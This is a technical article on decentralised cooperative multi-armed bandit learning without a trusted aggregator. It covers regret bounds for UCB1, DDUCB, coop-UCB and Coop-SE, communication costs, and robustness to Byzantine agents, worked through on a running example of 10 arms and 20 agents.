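# Decentralised bandit learning without a trusted aggregator

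## Many agents, one bandit problem and no trusted server

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options without knowing their average rewards. The name comes from slot machines, and *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, describes a gambler who must choose which of K machines to play in each trial. Clinical trials, advertising and packet routing have the same form. In the cooperative version, several learners face the same options at the same time. Each would find the best option sooner if they shared results, and the obvious way to do so is through a central server that collects everyone's reports and returns a combined estimate. Decentralised bandit learning without a trusted aggregator concerns the case where no such server exists, or where the learners have reasons not to rely on one.

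### Arms, rewards and regret

In the literature, the learners are called agents, the options are called arms, and choosing an arm is called pulling it. In the standard stochastic model, each arm has a fixed probability distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. A pull returns one random draw from that arm's distribution and gives no information about the other arms. An arm's gap, Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus its own.

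The running example has 10 arms, and every reward is either 0 or 1. One arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and the other nine have a mean of 0.5, so each of the nine has a gap of 0.1. Each of 20 agents pulls one arm per round for 1,000,000 rounds. Every agent is linked to every other, except in cases that use a ring, where each has two neighbours. In cases with lying agents, three of the 20 lie.

An agent learns about an arm only by pulling it. After 25 pulls, an arm's average reward has a standard error of about 0.1, which is as large as the gap. An agent that tried each arm 25 times and then settled on the apparent winner would often choose the wrong arm and lose an average of 0.1 in every remaining round. Exploration means pulling an arm to learn more about it, and exploitation means pulling the arm that currently looks best. An agent that explores too little risks settling on the wrong arm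 permanently, but one that explores too much wastes rounds on arms it already has good reason to think inferior.

Regret measures the loss from both errors as the expected reward an agent gives up compared with pulling the best arm every time. It equals each inferior arm's gap times the expected number of times the agent pulls that arm, summed over all the inferior arms. In the example, after a million rounds, an agent that chose arms at random would have a regret of 90,000, and one stuck on an inferior arm would have a regret of 100,000.

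The best-known remedy is UCB1, a rule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The agent pulls each arm once, and after that it always pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of pulls the agent has made in all and n is the number it has made of that arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. At t = 1,000,000 it is 0.53 for an arm with 100 pulls and 0.053 for an arm with 10,000, so a neglected arm eventually gets another try, and a well-explored one has to win on its average.

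Auer and colleagues proved that after T pulls the expected regret of UCB1 is at most

Σ 8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ,

with both sums running over the inferior arms. The proof is short enough to sketch. UCB1 can pull an inferior arm at time t only if the best arm's average lies below its true mean by at least its bonus, or the inferior arm's average lies above its true mean by at least its bonus, or the inferior arm's bonus is still more than half its gap. Averages that misleading are rare: for any given numbers of pulls, each has a probability of at most 1/t⁴, and over the whole run such accidents add only a small constant. The bonus, meanwhile, shrinks to half the gap once the arm has had 8 ln T / Δ² pulls. Each of those pulls costs Δ, which leaves 8 ln T / Δ. A smaller gap therefore gives a larger bound, because the agent needs many more pulls to tell the arms apart and saves only a little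 on each.

In the example, ln T is 13.8, so each inferior arm contributes about 1,105 and all nine about 9,950. This guarantee is loose. Auer and colleagues point out that the factor 8 is worse than the constant in the asymptotic optimum that Lai and Robbins established in 1985. For rewards of 0 and 1, that optimum is only about 610 here. A figure such as 9,950 is useful for comparison with other guarantees of the same kind, but it is a poor forecast of an agent's actual loss.

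### What a trusted server is worth

With many agents, regret can be measured individually or for the group. Individual regret is one agent's loss, and group regret is the sum over the honest agents, meaning those that follow the protocol. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) leaves dishonest agents out of the sum because they may pull any arm they like and their losses don't matter. Adding up bounds on every agent's individual regret gives a bound on group regret. A group bound limits individual regret much less effectively, since a group regret of 12,000 could mean that one agent lost 12,000 and the rest lost nothing. *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2024) therefore treats individual bounds as stronger and harder to obtain.

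If the 20 agents of the example never communicate, each runs UCB1 alone and the group's bound is 20 × 9,950, or about 199,000. If they all trust a server, it can receive every reward as it arrives and choose each agent's pulls, so the group acts as one UCB1 learner making 20,000,000 pulls. The logarithm of the number of pulls rises only from 13.8 to 16.8, and the bound for the whole group is about 12,100.

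| UCB1 guarantee in the running example | 20 agents alone | Trusted server |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls of each inferior arm, whole group | 221,000 | 13,450 |
| Group regret | 199,000 | 12,100 |
| Regret per agent | 9,950 | 605 |

Pooling reduces regret because of where the number of agents, N, enters the formula. Martínez-Rubio, Kanade and Rebeschini (2018) compare the same two cases in *Decentralized Cooperative Stochastic Bandits*. Total regret scales with N ln T for separate learners and with ln(NT) for a pooled group. In the example the ratio is 16.4, and a better constant than 8 would not change it. No protocol can do better than the best pooled learner, because a single agent with NT pulls can simulate anything that N agents do in T rounds, as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Distributed Bandit Learning*.

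The equivalence is not quite exact, because the 20 agents pull at the same moment and the server must choose all their arms before it sees any result from that round. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues show that a delay of d pulls adds at most d times the sum of the gaps to the regret of UCB. That is fewer than 18 units here, too few to require changing the figure of 12,100. With three dishonest agents, the benchmarks for the remaining 17 are a regret of about 169,000 if each learns alone and 12,000 if they pool their own reports perfectly.

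Many papers instead state bounds that hold whatever the gaps are. *Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Limited Communication* (Agarwal, Aggarwal and Azizzadenesheli, 2021) gives the two benchmarks in this form, with individual regret of order √(KT) for an agent alone and √(KT/N) with full sharing, where K is the number of arms. Pooling then appears to reduce individual regret only by a factor of √N, about 4.5 for 20 agents. The two accounts agree because the gap is no longer fixed. A worst-case bound has to cover the gap that produces the most regret for the amount of data available, and that gap is smaller for a group with more data, because the group can easily resolve larger ones. These bounds also omit constants and logarithms, so they can't be compared directly with the 9,950 and the 12,100.

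### Three ways of counting communication

Sharing information requires communication, which papers measure in units that look alike but differ greatly. Hu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, count broadcasts, so an agent that sends something to all its neighbours at once adds one to the total. If each recipient needs a separate message, point-to-point messages should be counted instead. Ledford and Regli (2026), in *Cost of Structural Learning under Censored Feedback*, note that an exchange among all N agents then takes on the order of N² messages. Agarwal and colleagues count bits, since a message that names one arm is far shorter than one that carries estimates for all of them.

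If each of the 20 agents sends all the others its estimate of the best arm, that takes 20 broadcasts or 380 point-to-point messages. Naming one of 10 arms takes 4 bits, so the 380 messages total 1,520 bits. If the agents instead share every reward in every round, the run takes 20 million broadcasts or 380 million point-to-point messages. Wang and colleagues call this baseline immediate sharing. They measure communication by how many numbers are transmitted, which is closely related to the bit count, and find that it grows as N²T for N agents and T rounds.

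These measures can change independently. Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2021), in *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication*, compress each reward to as few as 3 bits without worsening the regret bound, which reduces the size of the messages but not the number of messages. Barnea and colleagues treat message size and the number of rounds with communication as separate restrictions, with a different algorithm for each.

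### What can go wrong with one aggregator

An aggregator collects the agents' reports and combines them into a shared estimate. Much of the work on untrustworthy aggregators comes from federated learning, where a server trains one model from the updates of many participants who keep their data to themselves. The dangers carry over to bandits, and there are three kinds.

The aggregator may stop working. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption* (2025) criticises earlier encrypted schemes for this single point of failure and favours a threshold design, in which enough active aggregators can do the job together. The damage to bandit agents is limited because each still observes its own rewards. An agent that has kept its records can keep running UCB1 on its own, and the group falls back towards the 199,000 benchmark.

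Falsified results are much worse. According to *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), a compromised server can skew the weights it gives to participants, drop honest participants' updates, alter updates before combining them, or collude with dishonest participants to amplify their influence. A bandit server that persistently understated the 0.6 arm's rewards could keep every obedient agent away from that arm. Each agent would then lose 100,000 over the run, ten times the guaranteed maximum for an agent that had never joined.

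Regret bounds do not measure the exposure of private data, because exposure adds no regret. Xu and Klabjan (2024), in *Decentralized Blockchain-based Robust Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit*, warn that an agent's pull counts and reward estimates may reveal its sequence of actions and its cumulative reward. If an agent reports an average of 0.5 after 10 pulls of an arm and 0.545 after 11, anyone who sees both reports can work out that the last reward was 1. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Bandit*, give the example of hospitals choosing among treatments, where the arm is the treatment a patient received and the reward is how the patient fared.

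Solving one of these problems can leave another unsolved or make it worse. Kasyap and colleagues point out that encryption hides participants' updates from the server, which also makes malicious updates harder to spot. Cryptographic proofs of correct aggregation can establish that the server added up the reports correctly even when some participants lied in theirs.

Removing the server does not by itself protect anyone's data either. In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) attacked systems in which participants train neural networks by exchanging updates with their neighbours. They found that any participant could mount attacks that only the server could mount in federated learning, including reconstructing others' training data. Bandit reports are far simpler than neural-network updates, so these particular attacks do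 not transfer, but the underlying weakness does, because without a server the neighbours read the reports. Somebody must also set the system up, which in bandit protocols includes fixing the list of arms, the length of the run and often an upper limit on the number of liars. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists as an open problem what sort of trusted central authority a fully decentralised system still needs for setup.

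### Lying agents, corrupted rewards and adversarial rewards

Distrusting the aggregator is separate from distrusting the reports. In papers on "robust" or "adversarial" bandits, distrusting the reports can mean at least three things.

A Byzantine agent may act arbitrarily. It can pull any arm, invent reports, and report a reward of 0.9 for an arm to one neighbour and 0.1 for the same arm to another. The usual assumption limits the number of such agents but not the size or frequency of their lies. Honest agents do not know which others are Byzantine, though Zhu et al. and Hu et al. both assume that honest agents know an upper limit on the number or fraction.

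With corrupted rewards, every agent may be honest and still report false values, because an adversary changes rewards before the agents observe them. A faulty sensor or fraudulent clicks on an advertisement would have this effect. The adversary is limited by a budget C, the total size of all its changes over the run. Hu and colleagues describe Byzantine agents as having an infinite budget, and the example shows why a guarantee against one threat gives little assurance against the other. Three liars who misstate each reward by up to 1 for a million rounds inject up to 3,000,000 units of corruption. The 17 honest agents could lose at most 1,700,000 in total, even if they never pulled the best arm, so a bound of the form "usual regret plus C" would be useless.

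Byzantine agents are nevertheless easier to handle than corrupted rewards in one respect. If the budget for corrupting rewards grows in proportion to the length of the run, regret must too. *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) shows that regret can still grow more slowly than the length of the run when some agents lie in every round, provided they are fewer than half, because the honest agents keep sending clean reports.

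Communication may also spread corruption. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) compares agents that broadcast every raw reward, agents that broadcast running totals, and agents that only recommend an arm. In this analysis, a given corruption budget can do N times as much harm with raw rewards, because each of the N agents adds the same false reward to its own estimate; totals and recommendations avoid this multiplication. The contrast between raw rewards and totals is somewhat doubtful. Over a reliable channel, both give every agent the same sums and counts, so the factor of N seems to come from counting a false reward once for every estimate that contains it. The advantage of recommendations is clearer, because the agent that observes a false reward never shares it.

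Even if no agent lies, an adversary may choose the rewards themselves, as in the nonstochastic problem of Auer and colleagues, which makes no statistical assumptions about them. An arm then has no true mean for the agents to estimate, so the UCB1 benchmarks do not apply, and regret compares the agents' rewards with those of the best single arm in hindsight. Cooperation helps much less in this setting. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues report that agents who never communicate have a group regret of order N√(KT), against a lower bound of N√T for any protocol, so sharing can remove at most a factor of √K, about 3.2 with 10 arms. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) identified the best achievable rate on a network as a combination of √(KT/N), due to limited information, and √T/ρ^(1/4), due to communication over the network. Here ρ is the spectral gap, a number between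 0 and 1 that is small when averaging spreads slowly through the network.

### Robust servers, and two meanings of consensus

Several methods tolerate Byzantine agents but keep the server, so their guarantees fail if the server lies. Mitra and colleagues study linear bandits, where each arm has d known features and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Their server works in phases. It keeps a list of arms that could still be the best, divides the pulls among the agents, and collects each agent's estimate of the weights. From these it computes a payoff estimate for each arm that a minority of extreme reports cannot shift far, widens the confidence interval to allow for the remaining effect of false reports, and drops the arms that are clearly not the best. If a fraction α of the agents lie, each honest agent's regret is of order (α + 1/√N)√(dT), ignoring logarithmic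 factors, and a matching lower bound shows that the α term is unavoidable. If three of 20 agents lie, the factor in brackets is 0.37, compared with 1 for an agent alone. *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks* (2022) and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (2022) also rely on a central server, and the latter adds differential privacy, random noise that hides individual rewards from the other agents.

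Without a server, the agents have to arrive at usable estimates among themselves, and the literature uses "consensus" for two different ways of doing so. Zhu and colleagues use it to mean averaging consensus, also called gossip averaging, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' until all hold nearly the same one. This procedure relies on the agents being honest, and Hu and colleagues note that even a little corruption can make bandit algorithms of this type lose reward at a constant rate for the rest of the run. Xu and Klabjan mean something closer to Byzantine agreement, a protocol by which all honest members of a group end with exactly the same value although some members lie. The agreed value may still be far from an arm's true mean, depending on the reports that went into it.

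## Averaging estimates with neighbours: the DDUCB algorithm

Averaging consensus can nearly replace the server when all 20 agents are honest, each arm has the same reward distribution for every agent, and messages always arrive. To run UCB1 for the group, an agent needs only the group's total reward and total number of pulls for each arm. Each total is N times an average over the agents, so agents can do without the server if they can compute averages by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues built their algorithm, DDUCB (Decentralized Delayed Upper Confidence Bound), on this idea. In the running example, it guarantees a group regret below about 13,330 on the complete network, where every agent is linked to every other, and below about 16,140 on the ring.

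### How averaging works

Bandit agents observe new rewards in every round, so each agent averages with its neighbours and then adds whatever it has just observed. If x(t) is the list of the N agents' numbers and y(t) the list of new observations, the update is

x(t+1) = P x(t) + y(t).

This procedure is called running consensus. The gossip matrix P is an N × N table whose entry in row i and column j is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's number.

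The table of weights, P, must meet four conditions. The weight between two agents with no link must be zero. Each row must sum to 1, so that agents who already agree keep their shared number, and each column must sum to 1, so that averaging leaves the group's total unchanged. The last condition concerns the eigenvalues of P, the factors by which P stretches or shrinks particular patterns of numbers. One eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all agents hold the same number. All the others must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. On a ring of 20 agents, the weights violate this condition if each agent takes half of each neighbour's number and none of its own. If every second agent starts with 1 and the rest with 0, they swap values in every round and never agree.

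The eigenvalues also determine how quickly repeated averaging brings the values together. Any list of values is its average plus a sum of patterns of disagreement, and each round multiplies each pattern by its own eigenvalue. The slowest pattern to fade has eigenvalue λ2, the second-largest in absolute value, so after s rounds the remaining disagreement is at most |λ2|^s times the initial disagreement. The spectral gap is 1 − |λ2|.

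On the complete network, weights of 1/20 give every agent the exact average after one round, so λ2 is 0 and the gap is 1. On the ring, each agent gives a weight of one third to its own number and to each of its two neighbours' numbers, so λ2 = (1 + 2 cos(2π/20))/3 = 0.967 and the gap is 0.033. The pattern that averages out most slowly has high numbers on one side of the ring and low numbers on the other, and this difference takes 21 rounds to halve.

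Three agents in a line illustrate the process. The left agent has pulled an arm 18 times for a total reward of 9, the middle agent has never pulled it, and the right agent has pulled it 9 times for a total reward of 6. The arm's average reward across the group is therefore 15/27, or 0.556. In each round, each end agent adds two thirds of its own numbers to one third of the middle agent's, while the middle agent takes the average of all three agents' numbers, including its own. Each agent averages the reward sums and the pull counts separately, then divides the averaged reward by the averaged count.

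| Reward sum / pull count | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 / 18 = 0.500 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 9 = 0.667 |
| After 1 round | 6 / 12 = 0.500 | 5 / 9 = 0.556 | 4 / 6 = 0.667 |
| After 2 rounds | 5.67 / 11 = 0.515 | 5 / 9 = 0.556 | 4.33 / 7 = 0.619 |
| After 10 rounds | 5.03 / 9.08 = 0.554 | 5 / 9 = 0.556 | 4.97 / 8.92 = 0.557 |

From the first round on, the end agents' errors in both columns shrink by a third per round, because λ2 is 2/3 for this line. The ratio is a sensible estimate even before the numbers converge, because each reward gets the same weight as the pull that produced it, so the ratio is always a weighted average of rewards actually received from the arm. Averaging the agents' own averages, 0.5 and 0.667, would give 0.583, which wrongly gives the right agent's 9 pulls as much influence as the left agent's 18. Each agent can multiply its pull count by 3 to estimate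 the group's 27 pulls, which it needs for the uncertainty bonus.

New rewards are a problem because they take time to spread evenly. If the left agent pulls the arm again, the result enters its own totals with a weight of 1, three times the fair share of one third, and has a weight of 0 in the other two agents' totals. After one round the three weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and after two they are 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9. Each agent's estimate therefore gives too much weight to recent rewards from nearby agents and too little to recent rewards from distant ones.

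### coop-UCB: widening the bonus

Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *On Distributed Cooperative Decision-Making in Multiarmed Bandits*, dealt with this by making agents more cautious. In their algorithm, coop-UCB, each agent runs one averaging process for the reward sum of each arm and another for its pull count. It then pulls the arm with the highest ratio plus a bonus of

σ √( 2γ · (n + ε_c)/(N n) · ln t / n ).

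Here n is the agent's estimate of the average number of pulls per agent, σ measures the noise in the rewards, and γ is a constant greater than 1. If ε_c were 0, this would be an ordinary UCB bonus for a pooled sample of Nn pulls. A larger ε_c increases the bonus to allow for imperfect mixing, and the value of ε_c depends on the agent's place in the network.

In a simulated network of four agents with ε_c values of 0, 2.31, 2.31 and 5.43, agents with higher ε_c had higher regret over 500 runs. Landgren and colleagues explain that badly placed agents do more than their share of the exploring while the others exploit the results. Computing ε_c also requires all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of P, so somebody has to know the whole network. *Distributed Cooperative Decision-Making in Multiarmed Bandits* (Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard, 2016) introduced a successor, coop-UCB2, which replaces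 ε_c with a slowly growing function of time and requires agents to know only N.

Agents still share exploration unequally under coop-UCB2. In *Distributed Cooperative Decision Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits*, Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2020) simulated a star network in which four outer agents could communicate only through a central one. Although the star as a whole did poorly, its central agent did better than the best agent in a fully connected group of five, because the outer agents had done most of the exploring for it.

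Martínez-Rubio and colleagues point out that the original regret proof is also flawed, because it treats the number of pulls of an arm as fixed in advance, when in a bandit problem that number depends on the rewards already seen. They show that a wider bonus fixes this for coop-UCB and gives a very similar bound. In their 2020 paper, Landgren and colleagues handle the dependence for coop-UCB2 with a new concentration inequality.

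### DDUCB: waiting, and mixing faster

DDUCB keeps the bonus narrow and leaves out the newest rewards until they have mixed. It can wait because, as the previous section noted, a fixed delay adds only a limited amount to UCB's regret, however long the run.

The algorithm divides the run into stages of C rounds. Each agent keeps three sets of totals:

- Mixed totals hold older rewards that have already spread through the network. The agent chooses arms from these alone.
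- Mixing totals start each stage with the agent's rewards from the stage before. The agents exchange and average them in every round.
- Fresh totals hold the agent's own rewards from the current stage, which it does not yet share.

When a stage ends, the agent adds the mixing totals to the mixed totals, makes the fresh totals the new mixing totals, and resets the fresh totals to zero. The newest reward used in a choice can therefore be up to 2C − 1 rounds old. The mixed totals don't change during a stage, so the basic version pulls the same arm C times in a row. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues recommend that each agent instead count its own fresh rewards immediately, with a weight of 1/N.

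The bonus is √(4ησ² ln s / n), where n is now the agent's estimate of the whole group's pulls of the arm, s is the number of pulls by all agents that are included in the mixed totals, and η is a constant, set to 2 in the paper. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ² is at most 1/4, and using that value gives the UCB1 bonus, √(2 ln s / n). The published pseudocode has 2η where the text and the proof have 4η.

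How long must a stage be? The aim is for every reward to carry nearly the same weight, 1/N, at every agent, with an error of at most ε/N. Plain averaging gets there in ln(N/ε) / ln(1/|λ2|) rounds. DDUCB needs only

C = ln(2N/ε) / √(2 ln(1/|λ2|)),

rounded up. For the ring of 20 with ε = 0.05, ln(1/|λ2|) is 0.0332. Plain averaging takes 5.99/0.0332, or about 181 rounds, and the faster method takes 6.68/0.258, or about 26.

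The saving requires no extra messages, but each agent must store one earlier set of numbers. After s rounds of plain averaging, a pattern of disagreement with eigenvalue λ has been multiplied by λ^s. By combining each new average with their previous numbers, agents can change this factor to q(λ), where q is a polynomial of degree s. The polynomial must satisfy q(1) = 1 so that the average itself stays the same, and it should be as small as possible in absolute value between −|λ2| and |λ2|, where the other eigenvalues lie.

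Chebyshev polynomials solve exactly this problem. They start with T₀(x) = 1 and T₁(x) = x, and continue with

T_{r+1}(x) = 2x T_r(x) − T_{r−1}(x).

Between −1 and 1 they never exceed 1 in absolute value, and outside that range they grow as fast as any polynomial so confined can. DDUCB rescales them to q_r(λ) = T_r(λ/|λ2|) / T_r(1/|λ2|). With w_r = T_r(1/|λ2|), the resulting update of the mixing totals is

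y(r+1) = (2w_r / (|λ2| w_{r+1})) P y(r) − (w_{r−1} / w_{r+1}) y(r−1).

The two coefficients differ by 1, so the agent computes the plain average and then moves past it, away from the number it held a round earlier. After 26 rounds on the ring of 20 agents, plain averaging leaves 42% of the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement, while the Chebyshev version leaves 0.24%.

Two later papers, *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* and *Decentralized Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Feedback Delays* (2026), still use accelerated averaging and run it in blocks. The update in the second paper overshoots by a fixed proportion.

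### The regret bound

Theorem 3.2 of Martínez-Rubio and colleagues covers rewards that are subgaussian with variance proxy σ², which roughly means that extreme values are no likelier than under a normal distribution with that variance. With η = 2 and ε = 1/22, the group's regret satisfies

R(T) < Σ 32(1 + 1/11) σ² ln(TN) / Δ + (N(6C + 1) + 4) Σ Δ.

For rewards between 0 and 1, each inferior arm contributes 8 ln(TN)/Δ, plus one eleventh of that amount, to the first sum. The 8 ln(TN)/Δ terms give the UCB1 bound for a single learner making all NT pulls, and the extra eleventh covers the remaining error in the mixed weights. The second term depends on the network through C and does not grow with T.

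The proof follows the one for UCB1 with an allowance for delay. Once the group has pulled an inferior arm often enough, the agents have enough data between them to stop choosing it, but they can take about 2C rounds to find this out and may pull it up to 2NC more times meanwhile. The published factor of 6C is a simplification, and a sharper version of the bound in the appendix has a leading term of N(2C + 1).

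On the ring, the theorem requires a slightly longer stage than the 26 rounds above, because with η = 2 the proof requires ε below 1/21, and 0.05 is just above that. The prescribed ε = 1/22 gives C = 27. On the complete network, λ2 is zero, so the formula gives C = 0, but a message takes one round to arrive. The theorem holds for any C larger than the formula's, so C = 1 is allowed.

| Network in the running example | C | Part that grows with ln T | Network part | Bound on group regret |
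|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 13,200 | 130 | 13,330 |
| Ring, Chebyshev averaging | 27 | 13,200 | 2,940 | 16,140 |
| Ring, plain averaging | 184 | 13,200 | 19,890 | 33,100 |

Even on the ring with plain averaging, the bound is far below the 199,000 for agents that never communicate. With Chebyshev averaging, the ring's bound is a third above the trusted server's 12,100, and the sharper version would cut the network part of the ring's bound from 2,940 to about 1,000. All agents have equivalent positions on both networks, so in this case the group bound also limits individual regret. The limit per agent is about 670 on the complete network and 810 on the ring, compared with 605 under the server and 9,950 for an agent working alone.

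The network's shape matters more as the network grows. The slides for *Decentralized Cooperative Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Martínez-Rubio, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2019) show that, ignoring logarithms, the factor multiplying ΣΔ grows as N² on a ring, N^1.5 on a square grid and N on an expander, a sparse network with no bottlenecks. On a ring of 200 agents, the network part could be much larger than the rest of the bound for any run of realistic length.

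coop-UCB has a much weaker guarantee on rings. There the factor multiplying its logarithmic term grows as N², whereas DDUCB's stays constant. With one-third weights on the ring of 20, the repaired coop-UCB bound comes to more than 240,000, which is worse than no communication at all. A bound that weak is a poor guide to how coop-UCB would actually perform. A conference reviewer of Martínez-Rubio and colleagues objected that their comparison gave each neighbour a weight of one half, when equal thirds would mix better. The choice changes the constants but not the order of growth, since the spectral gap of a ring shrinks as 1/N² either way.

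### Lower bound and experiments

No algorithm can avoid a regret of order

Σ σ² ln(TN)/Δ + (N/K + 1) Σ Δ.

The first term is the Lai and Robbins limit for a pooled learner. The second reflects the opening round, when all N agents must pull an arm without any information and will spread over the K arms. DDUCB matches the first term up to a constant. Its second term may exceed the limit's by a factor of order min(K, N) ln N / √(ln(1/|λ2|)), which is about 164 for the ring of 20.

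Much of that factor may come from a weak lower bound. Another reviewer of Martínez-Rubio and colleagues noted that the bound is the same for every network, although distance between agents must add some regret. On the ring of 20 agents, a reward takes ten rounds to reach the opposite agent by any method, so a delay of 27 rounds cannot be far from the best possible.

Martínez-Rubio and colleagues tested DDUCB against coop-UCB on rings of 100 and 200 agents and on square grids of 100 and 225. The 17 arms had normally distributed rewards with variance 1. One arm had a mean of 1 and the others 0.8. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and the curves average ten runs. They tuned γ in coop-UCB's favour and left DDUCB at its standard settings. DDUCB's regret curve became almost flat after a few stages, while coop-UCB's was higher and still rising at the end.

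The experiments give good evidence that waiting for rewards to mix helps, at least on such regular networks, but they are much less informative about Chebyshev averaging. On the ring of 100, the formulas prescribe stages of 164 rounds with Chebyshev averaging and nearly 5,850 without it, more than half the run. The plain version was therefore run with the same short stages as the fast one, although the theorem does not cover this case, and the two performed comparably. Long stages may be more cautious than real problems require.

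### Messages, prior knowledge and trust

DDUCB's low regret requires a lot of communication. In every round, each agent sends every neighbour a reward sum and a pull count for each arm, which is 2K numbers, or 20 in the example. Over a million rounds, the group makes 20 million broadcasts. These amount to 40 million point-to-point messages containing 800 million numbers on the ring, and 380 million messages containing 7.6 billion numbers on the complete network. On the complete network, the agents would do better to send each other their raw rewards, which takes the same number of messages but makes each one much shorter.

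If agents can send only L numbers per neighbour per round, they can spread the same numbers over more rounds. A stage then lasts 2KC/L rounds, and the theorem holds with that figure in place of C. Sending one number at a time on the ring lengthens a stage from 27 rounds to 540 and raises the regret bound to about 71,500, still well under half the regret of learning alone. The volume of data falls by a factor of 20, but the number of messages does not change. The published analysis only counts real numbers, and Martínez-Rubio and colleagues were urged in the final assessment of the reviews to measure the load on each link more finely.

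Before the run starts, each agent must know N, its own row of P and an upper bound on |λ2|, or equivalently a lower bound on the spectral gap. A cautious guess about the gap is safe but increases regret. Each unnecessary round in C adds 108 to the regret bound in the example. The weights are easy to set if the agents know d_max, the largest number of neighbours any agent has. Each link gets a weight of 1/(d_max + 1), and each agent keeps the remainder for itself.

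The agents can also estimate N, their total number, by averaging. Each draws a random number, and the agent with the smallest, u, starts an averaging process with the value u while the others start with 0. Every agent's value approaches u/N. The messages also include u, so each agent can estimate N by dividing u by its own value. The agents don't need to know in advance who has the smallest number, because they drop any process that started from a larger number as soon as they hear of a smaller one.

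A simpler design would arrange the agents in a tree and pass totals up to the root and back, but the root would then effectively be an aggregator. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues rule out such global structures, partly because they want methods that could later extend to networks that change or lose messages.

DDUCB has no such privileged agent, but its agents must trust one another instead. At the start of each stage, an agent sends its neighbours its own unmixed totals, so they learn exactly which arms it pulled in the previous stage and the total reward from each. Every agent also accepts whatever totals its neighbours send, so a single dishonest agent that keeps adding invented rewards can shift the whole group's estimates to any values it chooses.

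## How few messages honest agents need

Agents running DDUCB broadcast in every round, or 20 million times in the example run. If everyone is honest and all agents face the same rewards, most of that traffic is unnecessary. The agents only need to find out which of 10 arms is best, and the protocols that send the fewest messages do this with a few hundred. That number barely depends on the length of the run.

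### Dropping arms together

Barnea and colleagues first asked how low every agent's regret can go on an arbitrary network when messages are free. They analysed Coop-SE (Cooperative Successive Elimination), in which each agent keeps a list of arms that could still be the best and shortens it as evidence arrives. In each round an agent

1. removes any arm that a neighbour's message reports as dropped,
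2. computes an average and a confidence interval for each remaining arm, from every reward it has seen or heard of,
3. drops any arm whose interval lies wholly below another arm's,
4. pulls the next arm on its list, in rotation,
5. sends its neighbours its new reward, the arms it has just dropped and everything it received in the previous round.

Let R = Σ ln T / Δ, summed over the inferior arms, be the regret of one agent alone with constants omitted. With N agents and K arms, each agent's regret under Coop-SE is of order

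R/N + K² + K √(ln T).

In the example, R is 1,243, and multiplying it by UCB1's factor of 8 gives the first section's figure of about 9,950. The bound's three terms are 62, 100 and 37, which add up to 199, compared with 1,243 for an agent alone. Because this bound omits constants, it can't be compared directly with the DDUCB figures. However, it holds for each agent separately, while DDUCB's bound covers only the group.

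The bound contains nothing about the shape of the network. Earlier bounds on individual regret grew with the diameter D, the number of steps between the two agents furthest apart. Barnea and colleagues also analysed a simpler algorithm with this weakness, in which agents use only rewards old enough to have reached everyone. All agents then hold identical lists, and each has a regret of order R/N + D ln K + K. For Coop-SE, a refined version of the bound replaces the last two terms with K times the smaller of D and K + √(ln T). On rings of different sizes, with the arms of the example, the two bounds are:

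| Agents on the ring | Diameter | Waiting for everyone's rewards | Coop-SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 95 | 162 |
| 200 | 100 | 246 | 143 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,313 | 138 |

Only the growth down each column means much, since the omitted constants may differ. With 2,000 agents, waiting for everyone gives a worse bound than learning alone, while Coop-SE's bound keeps improving slightly.

### Why the diameter drops out

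An agent that hears enough from nearby agents doesn't need to hear from the far side of the network. But nearby agents might have shorter lists and no longer pull the arms it is unsure about. Barnea and colleagues show that this cannot last long. If a stage of τ rounds separates two consecutive changes to an agent's list, all other agents within τ/4 steps of it have heard which arms it has dropped by the end of the first quarter. If one of them had learned of a further elimination before the halfway point, the news would have reached the agent by the three-quarter point and ended the stage early. So throughout the second quarter they all have exactly the agent's list, and their results from that quarter reach it before the stage ends.

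Any connected network has at least τ/4 agents within that distance, unless it has fewer agents in total. The evidence an agent receives therefore grows with the square of time, because more agents come within reach and each has more results to report. If K arms are on the list, the agent receives on the order of τ²/K rewards from each arm. It needs about ln T / Δ² of them to drop an arm with gap Δ, which takes on the order of √(K ln T) / Δ rounds. It pulls the arm itself in one round out of K and loses Δ each time, so its total loss from the arm is about √(ln T / K). This total doesn't depend on the gap, because a smaller gap makes the agent wait longer but proportionately reduces the loss from each wrong pull. The full proof must allow for arms that leave the list at different times, which makes the bound larger.

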